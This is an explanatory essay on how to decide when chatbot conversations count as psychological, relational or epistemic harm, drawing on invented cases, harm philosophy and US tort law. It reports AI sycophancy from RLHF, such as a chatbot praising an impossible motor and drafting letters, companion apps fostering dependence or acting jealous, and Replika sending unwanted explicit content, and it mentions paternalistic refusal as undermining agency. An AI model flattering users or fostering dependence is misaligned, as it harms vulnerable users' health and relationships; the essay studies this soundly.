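# Thresholds for counting psychological and social harms from conversational AI

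## What does it mean to count a chatbot conversation as harmful?

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People mostly use them for work, study and everyday questions. Some also turn to them for company or for advice about illness and family trouble, and news outlets and psychiatrists have described users whose mental health collapsed over weeks of such conversations. The term AI-associated psychosis covers cases in which psychotic symptoms appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis and does not specify what caused the symptoms. Families have also sued developers after suicides.

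Measuring how common these harms are requires deciding which cases to count. The counting threshold is how severe a case must be, and how strong the evidence must be, before someone records it as a harm from a chatbot. Courts, clinics, regulators and developers all apply some threshold, often without stating it, and they have reasons to set it differently.

### One case, four questions

The following case is invented. Daniel, 41, plans deliveries for a supermarket chain. He sleeps about four hours a night and spends most of his waking hours talking to a chatbot about magnets. Over six weeks he becomes certain he has found a way to run a motor forever without fuel. The chatbot calls the design elegant, then historic, and drafts letters to three ministries. Daniel stops going to work, and his employer dismisses him. In the seventh week his sister drives him to an emergency department, and a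 psychiatrist admits him.

The conclusion that the chatbot harmed Daniel combines answers to four questions: did he suffer a harm, was it serious enough to count, did the chatbot cause it, and did the model behave wrongly? Small changes to the story would change some of these answers but not others.

Suppose he never falls ill. He resigns, moves to a smaller flat and enrols in a physics degree, and a year later he is glad of it. The conversations have had a very large effect on his life, and his sister may be appalled, but it is hard to identify any damage. Or suppose he loses a fortnight's sleep, snaps at his sister, feels foolish and drops the idea. He was worse off during that time, but whether that counts as harm, as a hospital admission would, depends on the severity threshold, meaning how bad an effect must be to qualify, whatever caused it.

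In another version of the case, Daniel is again hospitalized, but he has bipolar disorder and stopped taking his lithium ten days before he opened the app. His notebooks already contained the motor and the letters to ministries before he sent his first message. Sleeplessness and grand ideas are common signs of mania, and a man in that state may talk all night to anyone or anything that replies. The harm is severe and the chatbot's replies were still bad, but the chatbot may have contributed nothing to the harm.

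A chatbot can also contribute to harm when its replies are sound. In another version of Daniel's story, every reply correctly explains that the motor would violate the conservation of energy, and several suggest sleep and a doctor. Daniel takes the corrections as proof that someone has tampered with the system to hide his discovery, and this belief puts him in hospital. The chatbot is a cause, because his illness would have gone differently without the conversations, but it is hard to name anything the model should have done otherwise, short of ending the conversation. Meanwhile, the flattery in the original story may reach ten thousand other people with magnet motors who laugh it off and come to no harm, even though the model failed in every one of those conversations.

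*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) draws on work by Zhang and colleagues, who studied conversations with the companion app Replika and distinguished four roles an AI can play in causing harm. A perpetrator does the harm directly, an instigator encourages the user to do it, a facilitator supplies the means, and an enabler supports something the user began. Daniel's chatbot looks like an enabler of the motor, which was his idea, and perhaps a facilitator of the letters. We can't tell from either label whether he would have ended up in hospital without the chatbot.

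### Psychological, relational and epistemic harm

Psychological harm is damage to a person's mental health or functioning, from lasting distress to psychosis. Daniel's breakdown is an example.

Relational harm is damage to a person's relationships with other people or to the capacity to form them, and it includes harmful dependence on a chatbot. For example, a widower might cancel his weekly lunches because an app is easier company, feel content for a year, and then have nobody to ring when he breaks his wrist.

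Epistemic harm is damage to a person's beliefs or to the ability to form and correct them. A false belief, such as faith in the motor, is the obvious example. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead places the core harm in what happens when a fluent, finished answer, with no visible uncertainty or evidence, bypasses a person's own evaluation. On that view, a woman who settles every question about her mortgage and medicines by asking a chatbot could suffer epistemic harm even if every answer were correct, because she has stopped weighing anything herself. This definition is much broader, so using it will produce a much higher count.

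The three kinds of harm overlap. Daniel has a psychotic illness, a false belief and a sister who no longer trusts him, so a register may count him three times if it counts harms but only once if it counts people. Researchers also draw the boundaries differently. The taxonomy in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) lists negative self-perceptions and impaired memory as relational harms, though a psychiatrist would probably call both psychological. Some of its definitions also include a cause. For example, it defines negative self-perceptions as ones users develop as a result of how the conversational partner makes them feel. Someone who applies that label to a transcript is therefore also judging, perhaps without noticing, that the chatbot caused the harm.

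### How a chatbot learns to flatter

A chatbot's training is a likely reason for it to praise an impossible motor. The network first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but doesn't teach it any particular way to behave. Developers then train it further. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains the model on examples of ideal answers, has it write answers, rates those with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Some of these signals come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, human raters compare answers to the same message and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores new answers in bulk. Developers can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the chat window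 in this training.

Raters, like people in general, like to hear that they are right. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, describes the result as a proxy failure. The developer wants something like accurate and useful help but uses approval as a proxy for it, and a system that maximises approval drifts away from the goal wherever the two differ. Universities have the same problem when they equate citation counts with intellectual contribution. In chatbots the drift produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Anthropic describes it as telling users "what they want to hear, rather than what is true and helpful".

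Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mechanism mathematically. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. As a made-up example, suppose the untrained model endorses Daniel's motor in 20 percent of its answers and corrects him in the other 80, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point higher. The share of endorsements rises to about 40 percent when β is 1 and about 65 percent when β is 2. A small bias among the raters can therefore become a large one in the product. In this account, though, training cannot amplify an endorsement that the untrained model never gives.

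*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examines two sources of pressure on chatbots to agree with users, besides human approval. One is automated graders, which are language models that score answers against written criteria such as supportiveness. The other is personalisation, where the chatbot receives a profile of the user or a record of earlier chats. The study uses the word sycophancy only for agreement where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. By this test, a reply that accepts Daniel's account of how tired he is would be fine, but one that calls his motor historic would be sycophantic.

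Long conversations may be more harmful. Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which the user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, because the input includes everything the user has typed, and the replies then strengthen those beliefs. They compare it to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other, but call many aspects of the proposal speculative.

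Sycophancy is one form of alignment failure, which is model behaviour that departs from what its developer intended or from the user's real interests. The developer's intentions can conflict with the user's interests. For example, if a company builds a companion app to be adoring because users who feel adored keep paying, the app may hurt users even when it works as intended.

When a developer publishes its intentions, outsiders at least have a standard to judge its models against. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, acknowledged that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it. It sorted risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, and Daniel's case could fit any of the three. The model might have pursued his approval over his interests, got the physics wrong, or followed his instruction to be encouraging.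 Each would need a different fix. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the new list of risks merges the first two categories into failures that originate with the model, a change he regrets.

The passages Mowshowitz quotes from the new version also warn that a model serves people badly if it "optimizes for immediate approval" and undermines a person's agency if it privately decides what that person really wants. A chatbot that refused to discuss magnets with Daniel for his own good could undermine his agency in this way.

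### How sure does anyone have to be?

A standard of proof sets how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker accepts it. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) describes the American hierarchy of standards. Near the bottom is reasonable suspicion, which lets a police officer stop someone briefly if she can state specific facts rather than just a hunch. "More likely than not", which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, means any probability above 50 percent and is the usual standard in lawsuits between private parties. Clear and convincing evidence must show that a claim is highly probable. The Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, requires "a firm belief or conviction" that it is. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for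 criminal convictions, must leave jurors firmly convinced but not mathematically certain. Not every standard has an agreed number. In a survey reported in Judicature, a legal journal, judges gave widely varying figures for reasonable suspicion.

Little more than the transcript and the dates is needed to suspect that the chatbot caused Daniel's breakdown. Showing that it more likely than not did so requires accounting for the lithium. Showing that it is "highly probable" might require medical records with no earlier episode, a friend who saw that he was well in the first week, and messages in which the delusion develops reply by reply. Proving the cause beyond reasonable doubt may be impossible in almost any individual case of mental illness.

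The US Supreme Court came close to saying this in *Addington v. Texas*, when it considered how sure a jury must be before a state confines someone indefinitely in a mental hospital. Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote that the subtleties of psychiatric diagnosis put certainty "virtually beyond reach in most situations". He also explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error. The two sides share that risk about equally in a dispute over money, while society takes on nearly all of it in a criminal trial. For confinement in hospital, the Court chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, because a mistaken commitment deprives the patient of his liberty while a mistaken release can leave a sick person without care. Daniel could face two of these standards in one year, since a court would need clear and convincing evidence to hold him against his will but only a probability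 above one half to uphold his claim for damages.

Anyone counting cases of chatbot harm can make two kinds of error. Over-inclusion means counting cases that are not harms, or that the chatbot did not cause. A missed harm is a real harm caused by a chatbot that the threshold excludes. Suppose there are a hundred reports like Daniel's, and in each one the available evidence gives a 40 percent chance that the chatbot caused the breakdown. A register that requires "more likely than not" records none of them and misses about forty real harms. A register that accepts reasonable suspicion records all hundred, about sixty of them wrongly. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only better evidence about the cases reduces both. Which error is worse depends on what the count is for.

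### Who is counting, and why

A court assesses harm to decide whether one party owes another money. Julia Smakman, writing for CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, gives the example of an invented user, Alex, whose anxiety deepens over months of using a chatbot. To win compensation, Alex must prove that he suffered harm, that the company should have taken more precautions, and that its failure to do so caused the harm. The court also judges the company's conduct, which can differ from the model's, since a company might test with reasonable care and still release a model that flatters users.

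Daniel's psychiatrist has to decide what to do tonight. Dohnány and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask how intensively a patient uses chatbots, how personalised the chatbots are, and how that use has affected the patient's beliefs, behaviour and social contacts. If the nightly sessions keep Daniel awake and feed the delusion, she can advise him to stop even if her evidence would never win a lawsuit, because the advice would do little harm if she is wrong. She does not need to decide whether OpenAI or anyone else was at fault.

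Drug regulators look for patterns across many patients. The same authors suggest a central platform where users, teachers and therapists could flag new kinds of case as they appear. It would be modelled on the Yellow Card scheme, through which Britain's medicines regulator collects reports of suspected side effects. They acknowledge that causality is difficult to infer from anecdotal reports. A single report would prove very little, but fifty about the same version of a product could justify an investigation, so it makes sense to accept reports based only on suspicion.

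A developer counts conversations to find out what to fix, so those with the ten thousand people who laughed off the motor matter as well as Daniel's. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such failures. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) moves further from measuring harm to the user and looks for eight risk behaviours, which are observable things a model does that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, such as asking a user to stay because the model needs the company. User distress can still help find these failures. OpenAI has automated judges pick out conversations in which the user's mood worsens and then check whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might explain it. The company uses the change in mood as a reason to investigate and does not train the model to improve it. That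 seems right, because a man will also feel worse when he learns that his motor cannot work.

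## When is a bad experience serious enough to be called a harm?

Whoever sets a severity threshold needs some view of what harm is, because measuring distress isn't enough. A correction can upset someone without harming them, and someone can be harmed while feeling perfectly well if something they depend on is failing.

### Setbacks to interests

The best-known view comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wanted to work out which conduct a liberal state may punish. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he defined harms as "setbacks to interest". In his sense, a person has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose by how it goes, as people do with their health, income and friendships. By his test, an interest is set back if it "is in a worse condition than it would otherwise have been" (quoted in Citron and Solove, *Privacy Harms*, 2022).

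Feinberg called the most basic interests welfare interests, because a person who loses them can hardly pursue anything else. His list included emotional stability and the capacity to keep up friendships, alongside bodily health, so it allows for psychological and relational harm. Passing disappointments and hurt feelings are not harms in his sense unless they go on to damage an interest. For example, a woman who feels hurt when a chatbot calls her novel dull has suffered a harm if she then can't work for three months. Cohen's *Harm* (2018) builds on Feinberg to argue that open academic discussion may hurt people without harming them, and that they have no claim to protection from it.

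Feinberg treated offence separately from harm. He thought a state could in principle regulate offensive conduct even where it does no harm, because being offended can impair a person's liberty much as a nuisance does. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, accepts that offence can impair liberty but resists the conclusion that the state may regulate it, arguing that regulation can teach people to take more offence.

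One part of the theory fits chatbots badly. In a separate essay, Feinberg wrote that nature or bad luck can block an interest but only human beings can "invade" one, so an earthquake causes harm in the ordinary sense but not in the usual legal sense. A chatbot is not a human being, so if anyone invaded Daniel's interests, it was the company that trained and sold the model. His illness is equally severe whether or not anyone did, which is a reason to judge severity before fault.

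### Compared with what?

A 68-year-old widower, whom we will call Walter, is a harder case than Daniel. Walter used to eat lunch every Thursday with three men from his old firm. Since his wife died, he has spent his evenings talking to a companion chatbot, and over a year he has given up the lunches for it. Two of the three men no longer call him. Walter sleeps well and tells his daughter that he is happier than he has been since her mother's death.

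Under Feinberg's test, Walter's friendships have suffered but his peace of mind has improved. Feinberg described a person's self-interest as the harmonious advancement of all his interests together, so someone has to weigh the damage to Walter's friendships against his greater peace of mind.

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it makes things go worse for him on the whole than they otherwise would have gone. Hanna makes this comparison exact in *Harm*, where an event harms someone overall if and only if he fares better in the closest possible world without it than he does because of it. The closest possible world is, roughly, how things would have gone with as little else changed as possible. If we could score Walter's life at 60 with the app and 70 without it, the app would have harmed him by 10 points.

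The second number is a problem because it depends on what Walter would have done without the app. He might have kept going to lunch and grieved in company. He might have dropped the lunches anyway and sat in front of the television, in which case the app did him good. Or he might have downloaded a rival app with the same design, with the same result. On a strict reading of the account, the first app did not harm him in that last case, because he is no worse off than he would have been without it. By the same argument, the rival would not have harmed him either.

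Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In their usual example, a thief robs a man moments before a second thief would have, and most people think the first thief still harmed him. Hanna defends the account against such cases. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, would revise it to compare what happened only with relevant alternatives. Someone asking whether a company should have built its app differently could then ignore the rival, since another firm's carelessness is not among the company's options.

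*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* counts a user as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or than if its makers had designed it more responsibly. So even if the app was better for Walter than television, his case counts if a more responsible design, perhaps one that asked about his friends on Wednesday nights, would have kept him going to lunch. This second comparison could count a great many cases as harms, because almost any product could be better. The paper limits it by excluding mere failures to benefit, but that distinction is hard to draw here. An app that acts jealous whenever Walter mentions his friends pushes him away from them, while one that never brings them up may only have failed to help.

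The right comparison is the counterfactual one, with how the person would have been without the app, even though nobody can observe this in a single life. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline instead, which compares the person with how they were before. Doctors and researchers could measure that more easily, but it can miss harms. Suppose a girl of 14 with no close friends starts talking to a companion and still has none at 18. She has lost nothing she had, but if she would have made friends without the app, she has suffered the kind of damage to a capacity that relational harm is meant to cover. The historical baseline also misleads in Walter's case, because he had just lost his wife, and many bereaved people feel better after a year whatever they do.

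### Can a contented user be worse off?

A person can be harmed without feeling bad, so what Walter told his daughter doesn't settle whether the app is harming him. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists reduced emotional well-being among the fundamental harms, along with reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships, which a person can suffer without minding. One of its examples is giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Walter may likewise enjoy the app every evening but also want to keep his friends, and his good mood doesn't show whether that second desire is being met.

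He may also not know what he has lost. Friendships fade quietly, and if he doesn't need help this year, he may not notice that nobody would come if he did. He is a bit like a homeowner whose fire insurance has expired, who has lost no money and still has his house but is alarmed when he finds out.

It would also be a mistake to overrule Walter too quickly. Perhaps he had found the three men tedious for years and went only because his wife thought he should. In that case, their silence doesn't set back anything he cares about, and a researcher who recorded a relational harm would be applying her own idea of a good retirement. His contentment is strong evidence, especially if he knows what has changed and could easily change it back. Asking him about Thursdays will reveal more of this than asking about his mood. Surveys of loneliness among companion users can indicate how common such men are,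 but not whether Walter's loss is a harm.

### How words for harm widen

Counting Walter as harmed stretches a word that people once kept for worse things. The psychologist Nick Haslam named this kind of stretching "concept creep" in 2016. Concepts of harm spread outward to new kinds of phenomena and downward to milder ones. Haslam's examples were abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) sets out the theory and the research that followed.

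In the 1970s, bullying meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The word then spread outward to adults in workplaces, to shunning and to intimidation online. Addiction also spread outward, from substances to behaviour such as gaming. Bullying spread downward too, to acts that are unintentional, happen once or target an equal. Downward spread lowers the severity threshold, usually without anyone announcing it. *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* gives the example of people lowering the threshold for bullying when they stop requiring repetition.

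There is decent evidence that psychologists' use of words for harm has changed. In about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, researchers found that addiction, bullying, harassment, prejudice and trauma came up more often over time, and that some of these concepts broadened. Official diagnoses changed less than critics expected. A meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, found no general loosening of criteria between 1980 and 2013. Some diagnoses did expand, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so written criteria may slow the broadening of concepts but don't prevent it.

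Haslam expected the broadening of harm concepts to have mixed results. When people began to call severe gambling problems addictions, they acknowledged how serious these were and made new kinds of treatment possible. People with broader concepts of mental disorder also view seeking help more favourably. The drawbacks he listed were over-sensitivity to minor harms, trivialisation of grave ones, constraints on expression, and a view of the world as full of victims and villains. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes a political split over this broadening, which many on the left see as an expansion of moral concern and many on the right see as growing fragility.

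An experiment that Haslam and colleagues describe gives some support to the worry about fragility. Experimenters led some people to hold a broader concept of trauma, and those people were more likely to suffer lasting psychological effects after watching a disturbing video. A single film clip is weak evidence about six weeks with a chatbot, but it raises the possibility that publicising a very broad count of chatbot harms would add to the suffering. Simpson has a similar fear about offence. Broad concepts can also affect judgments of fault. In another study, people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment thought the men responsible for workplace sexism had acted more deliberately.

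### Harms without a name

People sometimes widen a concept because they have discovered something. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor was sexually harassing her. There was no accepted term for what had happened, so when she applied for unemployment insurance she said she had quit for "personal reasons", and the officials turned her down. The women who took up her case chose the term "sexual harassment" when they needed a name for the subject to advertise a public meeting.

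In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood her best-known example of hermeneutical injustice. A person suffers it when a gap in shared concepts puts her at an unfair disadvantage in understanding her own experience or explaining it to others. Fricker adds that the gap must come from a group's exclusion from developing such concepts, a condition other philosophers dispute. The most important fact for counting harms is that Wood lost her job and her claim to benefits before anyone had the term "sexual harassment". An official who checked the claims only for recognised categories would have found no sexual harassment in any of them, even though it had occurred.

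*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) extends the same concept to the companion app Replika. Users reported that the chatbot shared explicit content without their consent. Many felt disgust and anger, and many kept using the app despite their unease, particularly those who depended on it for emotional support. Haslam could call this outward creep, because the concept now covers a program as well as a human harasser, while Fricker could say it closes a gap in our shared concepts. Both descriptions fit, and arguing about the word "harassment" won't settle which is better.

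It helps to describe the setback without using the disputed word. Wood lost her job and was refused benefits. Some Replika users had an unpleasant evening, which is a hurt in Feinberg's sense. Others relied for comfort on something that kept doing what they loathed, and they have a much stronger claim to have been harmed. However, people who lack a concept for their experience often describe it badly, as Wood did, so whoever collects reports should allow long answers as well as tick boxes.

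The way people classify an injury can keep it from being counted, even when they have words for it. Chamallas and Kerber (1990), in *Women, Mothers, and the Law of Fright*, argue that courts did this to women by valuing property and physical security above emotional security and human relationships. In *Lynch v. Knight*, an English case of 1861, Jane Knight complained that a slander had led her husband to force her out of their home. Lord Wensleydale, one of the judges, reasoned that a husband could claim for the loss of his wife's company and help because he lost services "capable of being estimated in money", but that a wife could not claim for the loss of her husband's because she lost only "the comfort of her husband's society", which the law could not value. Later courts treated a miscarriage that followed a terrifying near miss as an emotional injury, even though a miscarriage is physical.

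Sexism explains only part of this history. The rules about fright never mentioned sex, men brought such claims too, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended requiring physical contact as a way to separate genuine claims from fraudulent ones. But the history suggests that when judges called a loss "emotional", they were partly deciding whose losses to take seriously. Walter's loss is close to what Wensleydale thought the law could not estimate. Requiring a diagnosis can exclude people in a similar way. *Trauma Damages* (Chamallas, 2024) examines trauma from rape, racism and childbirth and explains why many victims cannot qualify for a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder.

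### Small and intangible harms

American judges and scholars have debated the same question in privacy law. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, marked the files of 8,185 people with an alert that their names potentially matched names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million, but in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete injury from the inaccurate alerts and could seek damages for them in federal court. The Court compared the position of the other 6,332 to that of someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer. The risk of TransUnion sending out their files later was not enough for damages, although an imminent and substantial risk can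 justify a court order to prevent the harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court wrote "No concrete harm, no standing," where standing is the right to bring a case. An intangible injury can qualify if it has a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. The majority refused to loosen this rule to suit "contemporary, evolving beliefs" about which suits courts should hear (Solove and Citron, 2021, *Standing and Privacy Harms*), which is close to a rule against concept creep. Justice Kavanaugh warned in the majority opinion that without a requirement of harm, Congress could let virtually any citizen sue virtually any defendant (ABA Journal, *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*). Four justices dissented, including Justice Thomas, who argued that courts had traditionally required a person suing over a violation of his private rights to allege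 only the violation, without proving damage.

Citron and Solove think the courts' idea of harm is too narrow. Many privacy violations cause each person only annoyance or anxiety, but they reach millions of people and the losses add up. They propose seven types of privacy harm, including psychological harm, harm to autonomy and harm to relationships. They also question why a lawsuit needs proof of harm, which may be irrelevant if the purpose is to enforce a rule. People interviewed for *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) reported harms outside these seven types, such as a loss of psychological safety.

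Suppose a companion app leads two million users to each skip one dinner with friends a month. Together they would miss 24 million dinners a year, but perhaps none of them would suffer a loss that a court or a hospital would recognize. The total is a good reason for a regulator to examine the app's design, but it does not justify recording two million cases of relational harm, because most of those friendships will survive a missed dinner.

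The desk drawer comparison also works better for deciding damages than for finding problems with a product. It makes sense to refuse damages for a letter nobody read, but a manager at TransUnion would still want to know that the company's software was producing such letters. The developer of a chatbot that had praised ten thousand designs for impossible motors would also want to know.

### Psychosis, dependence and other new labels

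The Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes "AI psychosis" as a media label covering several distinct phenomena. Torous, whom it interviewed, and his co-authors sort the cases by whether AI was the catalyst, the amplifier, the co-author or the object of a patient's delusions. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that people apply the label far too widely. They cite a definition by Yeung and colleagues that includes any onset or worsening of adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use. A woman with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less after long nights with a chatbot would meet this definition, even if she knows her worries are excessive. The definition therefore extends "psychosis" to a different disorder and to milder symptoms.

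Nielsen and Osler would call people psychotic only if they have become estranged from the world they share with others and hold rigidly to their own view of it, with distress, dysfunction or suffering. Someone can believe a false thing a chatbot told her, or fall in love with one, without losing touch with that shared world. Falling in love may even be an appropriate response to a product that a company designed to produce attachment. Nielsen and Osler also fear that users will hide their experiences from relatives and doctors to avoid being called psychotic. If they do, applying the term too broadly will itself cause harms to be missed.

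Yet they think the name is politically useful because it draws attention to the companies' design choices, and without strong regulation there are few other ways to hold those companies to account. Their evidence that this works is mixed. They write that public anger about flattery seemed to lead OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable, but that the company restored some of the friendliness within weeks after users complained. They also introduce the term existential drift for a gradual change in a user's sense of what is real that need not involve psychosis or delusional belief. Their motive is similar to Fricker's, since existing diagnoses may well miss such a change if it happens. So far, though, the term has no severity threshold, and it could come to cover milder experiences as easily as the label they criticise.

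Someone persuaded by Haslam would reserve "psychosis" for patients who would meet a clinician's ordinary criteria even if nobody mentioned a chatbot, and would want evidence of impairment before accepting "chatbot dependence", because people have already stretched the term "addiction" from drugs to games. Someone persuaded by Fricker would worry that the old criteria exclude whatever is new about these cases. Both could accept a register in which staff use new labels to sort reports and decide separately which reports to count. Staff could file Walter's story under "chatbot dependence" in his own words, then ask what has become worse for him and whether those things would have gone better without the app. They would learn less from the number of hours he spends on it than from the fact that two men no longer ring him, especially if he misses them.

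## Where does tort law set the bar for emotional injury?

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them, usually for money. Judges have argued for more than a century about which emotional injuries qualify, so tort law has long experience setting a severity threshold for psychological harm. Most of the leading cases concern negligence, where the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused her damage as a result.

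Courts have added tests for emotional injury that they don't apply to injuries like a broken leg, where the damage is rarely in doubt. Some concern how severe the injury is. Others depend on where the claimant was standing or whether anything touched her, so a person who is gravely ill can still lose. The tests matter most for people like Daniel, who survive with only psychological injuries, and less when a user dies by suicide, because death is a physical injury.

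### Impact, danger and bystanders

Lord Wensleydale's doubts in *Lynch v. Knight* applied to "mental pain or anxiety" when a wrongful act caused no other harm. *Emotional Disturbance as Legal Damage*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, suggests he saw such pain as a feeling hidden in a person's consciousness, too elusive for a practical court to handle.

The strictest American test required a physical impact. In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway* (1896), the leading New York case, a team of horses pulled up so close to a pregnant woman that she stood between their heads. The horses never touched her, but she miscarried, and the court rejected her claim. A scholar quoted in the Supreme Court of California's *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989) stated the obvious objection, that "a near miss may be as frightening as a direct hit".

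Many courts later accepted physical symptoms in place of an impact. Church (2009) treats both requirements as ways of making claimants prove that their distress is genuine. Under the second edition of the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, passing dizziness or vomiting did not count as bodily harm, but prolonged nausea or headaches might. Even a prolonged mental disturbance might count as an illness, which somewhat blurred the line between bodily and mental harm.

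The zone-of-danger test lets a claimant who suffered no physical impact recover for emotional injury if the defendant's carelessness put her at risk of impact and she feared for her own safety. In *Amaya v. Home Ice* (1963), the Supreme Court of California used the test to reject the claim of a mother who had watched a truck run over her seventeen-month-old son, because she had not been in danger herself. The judges feared that any wider rule would lead them into a "fantastic realm of infinite liability".

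The Supreme Court of California changed course five years later in *Dillon v. Legg*. A driver had struck and killed a small girl while her mother and sister watched. The trial judge let the sister's claim continue because she may have been close enough to be in danger, but dismissed the mother's because she was not. The Supreme Court thought it absurd for the outcome to depend on a few yards. It told judges to ask whether the driver could have foreseen the emotional injury, considering whether the claimant was near the scene, perceived the accident herself, and was closely related to the victim.

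Judges struggled to apply these guidelines consistently. One court let a mother sue after she ran up and saw someone pulling her three-year-old out of a neighbour's pool. Another rejected a claim by parents who reached their electrocuted child within a minute, because by then the child had let go of the water cooler that delivered the shock.

In *Thing*, the court turned the guidelines into requirements. A bystander now had to be closely related to the victim, be present at the event and aware at the time that it was injuring the victim, and suffer serious emotional distress. The distress had to exceed what a disinterested witness would feel, without being an abnormal response. Maria Thing lost because she had neither seen nor heard the car hit her son John. Her daughter told her about it, and she ran to the road, where she found him bloody and unconscious and believed he was dead. The majority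 admitted that its lines were arbitrary but thought people needed to know in advance when they could be liable. Justice Kaufman agreed that she should lose but accused the majority of "institutionalized caprice", and he questioned whether courts should compensate people for distress at someone else's injury at all.

Most American courts now follow some version of *Dillon*, according to the third edition of the Restatement. In *Downey v. City of Riverside* (2024), a mother was giving her daughter directions by phone when she heard a gasp, a crash and breaking glass. She sued the city over the layout of the junction. The Supreme Court of California held that she needed to know at the time that the crash was injuring her daughter, but did not need to know about any role the city played in it. A lower court had already accepted that she could be "present" by phone, and nobody challenged this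 on appeal.

A father who sits beside his son and watches a chatbot talk him into a crisis might have an argument under these rules, especially since California lets a bystander recover for an injury that unfolds over several days. The argument would be novel, because the bystander cases concern physical injuries to the victim. A father who only reads the transcript the next morning could not recover, just as Maria Thing could not, however much the transcript distresses him.

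### Direct victims

A chatbot's replies are addressed to its user, so the user is not a bystander. The closest American precedent is the Supreme Court of California's *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). A doctor wrongly told Valerie Molien that she had syphilis and advised her to have her husband, Stephen, tested. He did not have it either, but she suspected him of an affair and the marriage broke up. He sued over his distress, though he had no physical injury and had not been in the room when the doctor gave the diagnosis.

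The court held that he could sue as a direct victim because the doctor's carelessness was directed at him as well as at his wife. It also dropped the requirement of physical injury in such cases. The judges thought the requirement was a poor filter against false claims because it let in anyone with a physical injury, however slight, and kept out people whose grave injuries were purely mental. They also thought it encouraged people to exaggerate their headaches and nausea. The court required "serious" distress instead, borrowing a test from Hawaii under which distress is serious if "a reasonable man, normally constituted, would be unable to adequately cope" with it.

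Justice Clark, dissenting, called the new standards "nonstandards". He cited a 1944 survey of 301 lawsuits over injuries from emotional causes, whose author thought the claimant had proved causation by a preponderance of credible evidence in only 55. Clark saw no evidence that psychiatrists or jurors had become better at judging such cases since. The majority trusted jurors to judge distress from their own experience, with expert evidence where it would help. That is reasonable for a husband falsely suspected of adultery, but less reassuring for a man who has spent six weeks with a chatbot that calls him a genius, because few jurors have experienced anything like that.

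Later Californian decisions narrowed the category. In the Supreme Court of California's *Burgess v. Superior Court*, Justice Mosk, who had written the *Molien* opinion, complained of the majority's "gratuitous limitation" of it. Claimants now generally need to show a duty that the defendant took on, that the law imposes, or that arises from a relationship between them, and not just that the defendant could foresee the distress. In the same court's *Marlene F. v. Affiliated Psychiatric Medical Clinic, Inc.*, a mother alleged that the therapist treating her and her son for family problems had molested the boy. The court let her sue for her own distress because she was the therapist's patient too. A company that sells a companion app as emotional support has a relationship with its users that is a little like a therapist's with a patient, while a company whose customers use a general chatbot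 mainly for spreadsheets could more easily deny having such a relationship.

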